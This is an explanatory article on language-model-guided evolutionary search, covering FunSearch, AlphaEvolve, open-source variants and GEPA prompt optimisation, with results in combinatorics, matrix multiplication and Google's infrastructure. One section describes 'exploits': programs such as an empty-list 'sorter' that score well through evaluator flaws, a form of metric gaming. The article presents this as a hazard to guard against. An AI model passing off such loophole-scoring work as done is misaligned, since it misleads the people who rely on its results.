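# Evolutionary search guided by language models: how planning and selection combine, and the exploits they find

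## What language-model-guided evolutionary search is

Language-model-guided evolutionary search is a method for improving computer programs or other text by automated trial and error. A language model writes a changed version of an existing program, a scoring routine runs it and assigns a score, and the model then makes further changes to the best-scoring versions. Mathematicians have used the method on open problems, and companies on warehouse routes and demand forecasts.

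Google's tutorial for its system AlphaEvolve begins with the problem of placing 26 circles inside a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The short starting program does this poorly. It puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it, sixteen in an outer ring, and the last in a corner with almost no room to grow. Gemini, Google's language model, reads this program and writes a changed version, perhaps one that gives more space to the circles near the edges. Separate code runs the new version and adds up the radii. If two circles overlap, or one sticks out of the square, the score is minus infinity, and Gemini receives a short note on what went wrong. If the packing is legal and scores well, the system stores the program and may later give it to Gemini to edit again. Early attempts score roughly 0.8 to 1.0. AlphaEvolve has reached about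 2.635, the target that Sharma's *OpenEvolve* set for an open-source version of the system.

Every system of this kind has the same parts. A *candidate* is one program, or in some systems one prompt, that the search has produced and can score. The *proposer* is the language model that writes new candidates, usually by editing earlier ones. The *evaluator* is the code or model that scores each candidate. The *archive* is the set of stored candidates, and a *parent* is an archived candidate given to the proposer as the starting point for a new one. The *outer loop* is the procedure around the proposer that sends candidates to the evaluator, keeps some of them, and chooses which to show the proposer next.

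### Selection and planning

The outer loop only runs programs and compares their scores, and it encodes no knowledge of circles. This is *selection*, which optimizes by trying candidates and keeping those that score well. *Planning* optimizes by using a model of the situation to predict the results of options before trying any. For example, someone might look at a drawing of the packing, see that the corner circles could be larger, and plan to move their neighbours out of the way, without running any code.

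Planners also compare options, often a great many. A chess program, for example, examines far more moves than it plays. It tests them in its own model of the game, where a bad move has no consequences, while selection has to carry out each option to learn how good it is. The drawback of planning is that errors in the model lead to errors in the plan.

The vocabulary comes, with one change, from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on what people mean when they call something an optimizer. A selection process can produce any option in its search space, gets feedback on each one it produces, and is judged only on its final choice. Demski contrasts this with control, as in a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight in which every adjustment counts. Control is broader than planning, since a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without predicting anything. Demski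 also counts a chess program's internal search as selection, even though the moves it compares are imaginary. For evolutionary search, it is more useful to distinguish imagined trials from real ones. Demski makes this distinction too, noting that a search inside a model "can only do as well as its model can tell it", while the quality of the result depends on how it does in the real world.

One passage of the essay comes close to describing the systems that appeared a few years later. Demski observes that a powerful search algorithm needs some skill in choosing what to try next. It could even model how scores vary across the options and use that model to plan its next trial, which is worthwhile when each trial takes a lot of resources. When a language model fills that role, the result is *hybrid search*, in which the model plans what to propose and an outer loop selects among the proposals.

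In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell used the phrase "blind variation and selective retention" to describe how knowledge grows. Campbell applied it only to knowledge, but others have since extended it to evolution in general, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. At the lowest level, trials are blind, meaning that whatever generates them cannot foresee which will succeed. Selection then keeps the good trials and eliminates the bad ones.

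People do not solve most problems this way. Campbell's reply was that knowledge that has survived earlier trials can substitute for testing in the world by screening new ideas before anyone acts on them. He coined the term "vicarious selector" for this role. *The Principle of Blind Variation* gives the everyday example of a person with a practical problem, whose expectations about what will work come from past trial and error. A language model fits this description fairly well, because its predictions about which edits are likely to help come from code that programmers wrote, tested and kept.

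Campbell went further and claimed that all genuine gains in knowledge rest on this process. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles*, a book sympathetic to the idea, concedes that some ways of stating it make it true by definition. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, reports that more than half a century of argument has not settled the matter, and attributes this to vague terms. Simonton proposes describing each idea by three quantities: how probable it was that the thinker would produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much of that usefulness the thinker knew in advance. Blindness then comes in degrees. A random change to a program is at the blind end, a textbook repair is at the other, and a language model's edit to an unsolved problem is somewhere in between. According to the paper's subtitle, creativity is inversely related to this kind of foresight.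 If anything similar holds for language models, a proposer that predicts well may produce fewer surprising ideas.

It is hard to tell from outside how much planning a proposer does, but its written responses can show some of it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) prints an illustrative response in which the model is improving an image classifier. Before giving any code, the model notes that the network has only three blocks and predicts that more capacity and some regularization (a guard against overfitting) will raise performance. It then gives the edit, which the evaluator runs to test the prediction. The written reasons may not be what produced the edit, but they show that the model made a prediction before the trial.

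Two familiar methods also score large numbers of attempts. Gradient training, the method that produces language models, adjusts a network's numerical weights slightly after each batch of scored outputs, and Demski counts it as selection. Best-of-n sampling, or *independent sampling*, draws many candidates from the task description alone and keeps the best, so no attempt benefits from an earlier one. In evolutionary search, later attempts build on earlier ones, but the proposer's weights usually stay fixed. Its improvements accumulate in the archive as text or code that a person can read. Novikov and colleagues write that Google's engineers chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning to produce a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, partly because the resulting code was easier to interpret, debug and deploy. The same paper cites an exception to the fixed weights, a system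 by Surina and colleagues that keeps retraining its proposer while the search runs.

### Intended task and exploit

In the packing puzzle the evaluator measures almost exactly what the puzzle asks for. Most jobs are harder to pin down. Suppose a programmer wants fast code for sorting a list, and writes an evaluator that times each candidate and checks that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. The search might come back with this:

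```
def sort_list(items):
    return []
```

A program that returns an empty list scores well because an empty list has nothing out of order and takes almost no time to produce. The *intended task* is what the programmer wanted done, as opposed to what the evaluator measures. Here it was to return the same items in order, but the evaluator never checks that the items are still there. The program is therefore an *exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task correspondingly well. A program that sorts short lists properly but drops items from long ones to save time is also an exploit, even though it does part of the task.

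The two-line program has not tampered with the evaluator. Google's tutorial emphasizes that Gemini can rewrite only the code between two marker comments, while the scoring code stays frozen outside them. According to the tutorial, this lets the search improve a program "without gaming the metric". Freezing the scoring code prevents the proposer from editing it, but does not rule out the empty list. InfoQ's (2026) report on AlphaEvolve's commercial release warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss.

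Much of the human work therefore goes into the evaluator. The Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve on its 28-day sales forecasts. The company wanted to keep products in stock, so it needed a more complex evaluator than a plain accuracy score. According to a Coolblue data scientist in the announcement *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the evaluator combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over the full period and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little.

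A first formulation of a problem can be quick to prepare, but getting it right can take far longer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and needed, on average, no more than a few hours to prepare each one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes experts who knew their subject but still spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that the evaluator needed to steer the search toward valid solutions.

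### From genetic programming to a commercial product

People were evolving programs long before language models existed. Genetic programming keeps a pool of programs, changes them at random, sometimes splices two together, and lets the better ones reproduce. It has had successes in scheduling and in finding formulas that fit data. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, name two obstacles that kept it from going further. The first is that researchers often had to specify in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which limited what could evolve. The second is that random changes work poorly on code, because altering one symbol often changes everything a program does, while a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour only a little.

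To fix this, they had a language model make the changes. The model was trained on edits from GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers explain the purpose of each change in a short message. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model wrote a matching edit.

The researchers compared the language model with random mutation on a small repair task. The correct program adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the two to a three, and gave each method a single step to fix them all. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as bugs were added, and with all five it failed in all 100,000 trials. The language model could still repair the program in one step. The test is narrow, since a working answer was known and lay one edit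 away, but it isolates random mutation's inability to make several changes that only help together.

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used this model in an outer loop to evolve Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots. Starting from mediocre hand-written code, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain absent from the model's training data. They then trained the model further on the programs the search had found, a step most later systems left out.

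*Language Model Crossover* (2023) put several parents into the prompt of an ordinary language model, rather than one trained specially on edits, and let the model continue the pattern. On the same walking robots, the method generally did better with more parents in the prompt. In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, which used a pre-trained model and an evaluator to find record-size solutions to a long-standing problem in combinatorics. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) called this the first discovery made with a language model on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics.

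AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and extended the method from single short functions to whole files of code. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that it used the same basic idea as FunSearch, with significant technical extensions. Open-source versions appeared soon afterwards. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and opened it to everyone on July 9, 2026. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator. The payments company Klarna, an early user, told Google that its search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

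Specialists in evolutionary computation still tend to see language-model-guided evolutionary search as a branch of their own field. The workshop paper *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) treats these systems as genetic programming with a language model as the mutation operator, which searches the space of programs in a more guided way than earlier operators.

### What the hybrid inherits

That guidance takes a lot of computation. A computer looking for a graph with certain properties can add and remove edges at random with almost no computation per attempt, but a call to a language model takes vastly more. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that a search through programs often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search, so each proposal has to be correspondingly better for the guidance to be worthwhile. Demski's essay gives the general rule that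 the easier it is to evaluate an option, the less cleverness a search needs, until at the extreme it can check everything.

Lehman and colleagues pointed out that genetic programming can in principle evolve any kind of program, including kinds that are absent from a language model's training data, where the model alone has little to go on. They expected the combination to reach programs that neither method could get close to alone. This leaves open how much of a result, such as a better packing or an empty list that passes a test for sorting, is due to the model's predictions, and how much to an outer loop that tried thousands of candidates and kept those that scored well.

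## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work, step by step

In FunSearch, the language model writes one short function, and code that people wrote in advance does everything else. AlphaEvolve's model can read and change more, and the system uses far fewer attempts. The outer loop of each system can be written in a few lines.

### FunSearch's loop

In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt FunSearch for mathematicians who are not machine-learning specialists. Their example is a graph problem in which the goal is to connect as many pairs of N points as possible without forming a closed loop of four edges. The user supplies three Python functions.

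- `priority` takes a pair of points and returns a number. The model rewrites this function and nothing else.
- `solve` starts with no edges and works through the pairs from the highest number to the lowest. It adds each edge unless that edge would complete a loop of four.
- `evaluate` counts the edges in the finished graph, and the count is the score.

Since `solve` rejects illegal edges, even a nonsensical `priority` produces a legal graph, though a small one. Ellenberg and colleagues think FunSearch works best in such "hard-soft" settings, where the model's code can be imprecise because rigorous code constrains it. The user can also write `solve` so that every solution has a certain symmetry. How well a priority function works depends on `solve`, so `solve` stays the same for the whole run.

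FunSearch divides its archive into *islands*, populations of programs that evolve separately. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an island.
2. Draw two programs from it at random, giving higher scores a better chance. Among programs that score alike, the original FunSearch also favours shorter ones.
3. Sort the two by score. Rename the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`, and put both in a prompt that ends with the empty header of `priority_v2`.
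4. Have the model write the missing function.
5. Run the new function inside `solve`, score the result, and store the program on its island if it works.

The prompt contains a program, then a better one, then a blank space for a third, so the version numbers make a further improvement the natural continuation. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which describes a later use of FunSearch, also includes an explicit instruction to the model: "On every iteration, improve priority_v1 over the priority_vX methods from previous iterations."

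Without islands, the descendants of one early success could take over the whole archive. FunSearch periodically clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts them with programs from the other half, so that it doesn't keep using model calls indefinitely on a line of programs that has stalled.

Even so, a run can get stuck. Ellenberg and colleagues compared eight short runs, which cost $4 in total, with single long runs that cost $25 each. On two of their three test problems, the best short run beat the long runs, and on the third it tied with the better long run. The researchers suspect that the model's own earlier programs, which keep appearing in the prompt, influence it too strongly.

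### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A *cap set* is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Addition here is digit by digit and keeps only the remainder after division by three. Geometrically, the lists are points in an n-dimensional grid that wraps around at its edges, and no three points of a cap set lie on a line.

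The card game Set is the case n = 4. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values each, and a group of cards is a cap set if it contains no valid "set". The largest such group has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6, where it is 112.

Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and more than 10^1975 ways to choose some of them, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes, so no computer can check every choice. FunSearch uses the same kind of `solve` function as in the graph problem. The function takes points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple.

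If `priority` gives every point the same number, `solve` goes through the points in counting order. With two digits, it accepts 00 and 01 and skips 02, because those three add up to zeros modulo 3. It then accepts 10 and 11 and has to skip the last four. The four accepted points are the maximum in dimension 2. With eight digits, the same rule keeps exactly the lists that contain no 2, which gives 2^8 = 256 points. The record before FunSearch was 496, and FunSearch evolved a priority function that reaches 512.

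Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. Its size is roughly Λ^n, where Λ is a constant whose exact value is unknown. FunSearch raised the best lower bound on Λ from 2.2180 to 2.2202, according to the history in Lu (2026), *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. The upper bound is about 2.755. The researchers could read the evolved programs, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the code led them to look for symmetric building blocks, which gave the better bound.

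A typical small run does not get near 512. Ellenberg and colleagues tried seven language models on dimension 8, with eight runs each, and the best result was 448. Their runs were small, whereas the original system drew millions of samples. They also warn that newer models may have seen the record-setting program in training, which makes the problem less useful as a test.

### What AlphaEvolve changes

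Novikov and colleagues set out the main differences between the two systems roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
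| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, feedback and background material |
| Scores per candidate | One | One or more |

An existing codebase can contain several marked blocks that the model may edit, and the code outside them stays fixed. The starting program has to run, but it can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number.

To make a new candidate, AlphaEvolve draws a parent from the archive, along with a few other programs as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and instructions for making changes. In the image-classifier example from the AlphaEvolve paper, the prompt includes the parent, which has 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier program with 79.6%. Users can add equations, advice or research papers. To vary the prompts, AlphaEvolve can pick at random between alternative wordings. It can also have the model write instructions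 for itself, which evolve in a separate archive.

The model usually replies with a set of edits. Each edit contains an exact copy of a piece of the parent's code and the text to replace it. In the classifier example, one edit replaces three network blocks with six, and another switches to a different training algorithm. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements and sends the resulting program to the evaluator. For very short programs, it can prompt the model to rewrite the whole program instead.

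AlphaEvolve, the 2025 system, used two models to suggest changes to programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and made most of the suggestions, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro made fewer but better ones.

A new program first runs on a small version of the problem, which exposes most faulty code using little computing time. It must then do well on each test to move on to a harder one. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates that it can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate each one. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

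The evaluator may return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on additional measures often improved results, even when they cared about only one measure. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different measures tend to be built differently, and showing the model more varied programs leads to more varied proposals.

### Islands and MAP-Elites

An archive that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's archive draws on the islands from FunSearch and an algorithm called *MAP-Elites*.

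MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by their characteristics, regardless of score. The axes might be program length and code complexity, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives as examples. Each cell holds at most one program. A new program takes its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program.

A search on the circle-packing puzzle might find a 200-line program that scores 2.6 and a 20-line program that scores 2.3. A simple ranking would soon drop the short program. MAP-Elites puts the two in different cells, so the short one stays until the search finds a better short program. Its approach might be easier to improve, which would make it a *stepping stone*, an intermediate candidate from which the search can reach a better one.

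Islands separate programs by ancestry, so two islands can end up with similar code, whereas MAP-Elites separates programs by their properties, regardless of ancestry. Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve's archive is "inspired by" a combination of the two, so the builders of open-source versions had to work out the details.

### Evolving a search instead of a solution

Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues offset the high cost of model calls with a *search mode*, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, and receives that construction's score. One model call can therefore start a search through millions of possibilities.

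The new program receives the best construction found so far and tries to improve on it. Early in a run, the programs that do well tend to search broadly and make large gains, while later ones make small, specialized adjustments. Several programs in succession may therefore produce a record construction that none of them could have found alone. A program's score also depends partly on when it ran, since later programs get a better starting point.

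The evolved search programs are often hard to understand, but the constructions they produce are ordinary mathematical objects that anyone can check.

When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general formula, they used a *generalizer mode* instead. In this mode, the candidate must produce a construction for any problem size, and the evaluator averages its results over many sizes. They applied it to Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions over a finite number system. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved that the construction worked and derived its exact size. Another system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

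AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems the team tried and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. It fell short on the other eight. The improvements were small, and some of the problems already had complete solutions, so a match was the best possible result. Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told Quanta that a specialist could have obtained any of the results in a few months. The team spent a day or two on each, often in fields outside their expertise.

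AlphaEvolve worked best when a slightly better construction also got a slightly better score. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the more obvious count of touching pairs, which does not change when two cylinders move closer without meeting. They concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

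Researchers sometimes discover something in the output that they weren't looking for. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations with a large value of a number called the d-invariant. It ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of Python. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines whenever the number of items being permuted was a power of two. When the mathematicians worked out what those lines did, they found enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of the cube, in a structure that people had studied for decades.

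### Matrix multiplication

The headline result of the 2025 AlphaEvolve paper is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in school needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. In the 56 years before AlphaEvolve, nobody found a method with fewer than 49 that worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

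The gain grows with matrix size because large matrices can be split repeatedly into 4×4 grids of smaller ones. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level reduces the growth in work for an n×n matrix from about n^2.807 to about n^2.792.

As in search mode, the evolved program searched for solutions, in this case using numerical optimization to find methods for multiplying matrices. The researchers began with a standard optimizer, and the evaluator ran each edited version from several random starting points. The score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it got there. To make sure a method was exactly right, the evaluator rounded its coefficients to whole numbers or halves. After 15 rounds of edits, the model had changed how the optimizer started, how it used random noise and what it penalized. The approach lowered the best known number of multiplications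 for 14 matrix sizes.

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a result about MAX-4-CUT that required a faster evaluator. MAX-4-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Computer scientists already knew that, in the worst case, getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best division is as hard as a large class of problems that they believe have no fast solution. The proof relied on a small network called a gadget, and a better gadget would give a stronger theorem.

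AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 points, which lowered the factor to 0.987. Checking gadgets of this size was very slow, so Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to make the checking code 10,000 times faster. A mistake in the faster code could have let a bad gadget through, so they checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program.

### Gains at Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software, and the figures below are the company's. One job was to improve the rule by which Borg, its scheduling system, chooses a machine for each task. A poor choice can fill a machine's memory while much of its processing power sits idle. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free processing power that the task needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine the score

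$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the task would use up both resources in the same proportion. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the task, which means that a bad rule could waste capacity but could not place a task where it does not fit.

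Before using the rule, the engineers tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, a practice called *held-out evaluation*. The rule passed, and in daily use it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

In a second project, AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications that Google's chips perform when training Gemini. The method it found made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed. In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up a version of the attention calculation, a central part of most language models, by 32%.

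AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a Google chip, although other design software later found the same saving independently. By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues were calling AlphaEvolve a regular tool for chip design. They also credited it with cutting the extra writing to disk in Google's Spanner database by 20%.

### Open-source versions and coding agents

People outside Google rebuilt the loop and experimented with its archive. OpenEvolve stays close to AlphaEvolve's published design, with islands and a MAP-Elites grid. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to search for matrices of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern.

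*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) compares several later systems. ShinkaEvolve adds a novelty filter and tracks which language models have been giving good proposals, so that it can use them more often. During a run, AdaEvolve adjusts how widely each island explores and how much effort each island gets, and it offers new guidance when progress stops. EvoX goes further and evolves the rules for choosing parents and inspiration, although a fixed monitor decides when to replace those rules.

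It is unclear how much these refinements help. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison in which Gupta and colleagues gave each of 30 fixed search strategies the same budget. No strategy consistently beat a simple baseline across models and problems, and OpenEvolve's complete recipe ranked last.

In 2026, several groups instead replaced the proposer's single model call with a *coding agent*, a language model that can open files, run programs and work through many steps before it submits anything. At first, the outer loop still chose the parent. In Vesper, the agent can look through the whole archive, but an island rule chooses the parent and loads its code before the agent starts. In AlgoEvo, the agent decides when to inspect, edit or test its code, but a fixed formula determines which earlier design it works from.

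AgentDiscover also lets the agent choose what to build on. The agent works in a sandbox and stores its ideas, candidates and lessons in a database. It can choose parents as MAP-Elites would, with one query for the best candidate for each idea. It can also use another rule or make one up. When an agent gets stuck or its context grows too long, it writes down what it has learned and stops. A new agent then takes over with the same database but without its predecessor's train of thought.

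Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that, on eleven mathematical and engineering tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every system that used the same model. Its programs would have won seven past AtCoder contests, in which human programmers compete on optimization problems. The team also had to repair exploitable flaws in several evaluators from earlier work.

Such an agent takes over part of the outer loop's work by planning which parent to use as well as what to change. It can also try dozens of ideas privately before it submits one, so the number of scored candidates is a much poorer measure of how many trials took place. A separate server still does the official scoring, where the agent cannot reach it.

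### Which records still stand

Several of AlphaEvolve's 2025 records have been beaten. One was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve had raised the known minimum from 592 to 593. In April 2026, AI agents raised it to 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform where they submit solutions and build on each other's work. According to Together AI, the company behind the platform, one agent found the basic arrangement, in which the spheres still overlapped very slightly. Several agents then reduced the error and rounded the coordinates to whole numbers. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) has since reported new records in nineteen dimensions.

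AgentDiscover beat the best published bound on the first autocorrelation inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis on which AlphaEvolve had set a record in 2025. For packing 26 circles into a square, *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system, reports radii that sum to 2.636, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635. AlphaEvolve's more precise figure was 2.6358, so much of the difference may be due to rounding.

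The count of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices has held up better. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive $\langle$ 4x4x4:48 $\rangle$ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) still started from 48 multiplications, and reduced the accompanying additions and other fast operations from 315 to 204. A method with 47 multiplications has existed since before AlphaEvolve, but it works only in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found lower counts than previously known for some other matrix sizes.

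FunSearch's cap set record in dimension 8 has outlasted its bound on the growth of cap sets. *\(X\)-evolve* (2025), another search guided by a language model, raised the bound only from 2.2202 to 2.2203. In November 2026, Lu used a new recursive construction to prove a bound of 2.2292, a gain about four times as large as FunSearch's.

*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) has a table in which 512 was still the record for dimension 8 that month. Holden also set a record in dimension 9 by enlarging a 236-point cap set published in 1994. The new cap set has 1,104 points in three parallel layers. The two outer layers have 512 points each and are copies of FunSearch's set in different coordinates.

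## How the same loop improves prompts

A candidate can also be a prompt, an instruction to a language model. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' emails, and the model keeps leaving out the delivery date. The search can try new wordings of the prompt on sample emails. This requires a second model in addition to the proposer, the *task model*, which follows each prompt.

Prompts are harder to score than most programs. FunSearch's cap set function builds the same set every time, so one run gives its exact score. A task model can answer the same question differently each time, and a prompt's score is usually an average over a few dozen examples, sometimes with another model as the judge. Some prompts therefore win by luck, and a longer search makes this more likely. In Chen's *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), one prompt scored 96.7% on the examples used for selection and 51.5% on the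 test set. The test questions may have been harder, but that less easily explains why, on a set of mathematics problems, a longer search raised scores on the selection examples and lowered them on new problems.

Results also vary between runs of the same search. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, ran the prompt optimizer GEPA ten times on questions about ambiguous pronouns. Accuracy averaged 69.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points.

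A small edit to a prompt can have a large effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tuned a prompt that had a model rate 54 software projects from 1 to 5. Four rounds of rewriting the grading criteria did not improve exact agreement with the reference ratings, most of which came from another model. When Wahi then had the model give its reasons before the rating instead of after it, exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

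A winning prompt also goes in front of every later input, whereas FunSearch's cap set can be used without rerunning the program that built it. A mistake in the prompt can therefore affect answers to questions that were not used in the search.

### From OPRO to GEPA

Several prompt search methods appeared in 2023, differing mainly in how they produced new wordings. OPRO shows the proposer a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. On school mathematics problems, it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." EvoPrompt borrows from genetic algorithms and has the proposer combine parts of two parent prompts, then alter the result. Promptbreeder gives the proposer a written instruction for changing a prompt, and evolves those instructions as well. Singhal and colleagues note that OPRO and Promptbreeder can find odd phrases that raise scores but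 are hard for a person to build on.

In *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) have the proposer read the transcript of a run as well as its score, because the score alone leaves out most of what the run reveals. If a system answers a question wrongly, for example, it scores zero, but the transcript may show that it searched for the wrong document.

The method can improve systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. It first divides the available examples into a feedback set, which the proposer learns from, and a *Pareto set*, which the outer loop uses to compare candidates. After scoring the starting prompts on the whole Pareto set, it repeats these steps:

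1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Choose which of the parent's prompts to change, taking each in turn.
3. Run the system on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the task model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any comments from the evaluator, such as compiler errors.
4. Show all this to the proposer, which works out in words what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score rises.
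6. Add a surviving version to the archive and score it on the whole Pareto set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the Pareto set.

The proposer plans in step 4, where it predicts which wording will prevent the failures it has read about. Steps 5 and 6 are selection. Step 5 saves money by removing most bad edits early, but the batch is small, so a useless edit can pass and a good one can fail.

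One of the systems in the paper answers questions that require several documents. It searches once, summarizes what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that query was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice. According to the new prompt, the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, so the second query should target what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

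### Choosing a parent with a Pareto set

Selection in step 1 is not based on average score. Suppose the archive holds three prompts and the Pareto set has three examples, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

GEPA first lists the prompts with the best score on each example. A leads on example 1, B leads on example 2, and A and C tie on example 3. It then removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as high on every example and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so C drops out. A now leads on two examples and B on one, and GEPA draws the parent at random in that proportion, choosing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

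A search that always edited the top scorer would choose A. One that kept the two best averages would keep A and C, even though C doesn't beat A on any example. B has the worst average but does best on example 2, and the proposer may be able to keep whatever makes that possible while fixing the rest. B is useful only as a starting point for better prompts, and if the search ended now, GEPA would still return A.

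The idea resembles MAP-Elites, with examples in place of grid cells. Because a prompt's scores are noisy, one lucky answer can put a poor prompt among the parents, a weakness that would not show up in the packing puzzle.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule by changing only how GEPA chose parents. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, the starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Always editing the best candidate raised the average to 54.9%, keeping the best four raised it to 54.0%, and the Pareto rule raised it to 61.3%. In a search tree shown in the paper, the version that always edited the best candidate found one improvement straight away, then spent the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

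### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves the task model by changing its weights and leaves the instructions alone. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used version of it that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO had 24,000 runs of the system for each task. GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The current version of the paper gives these test scores for Qwen3 8B, in percent:

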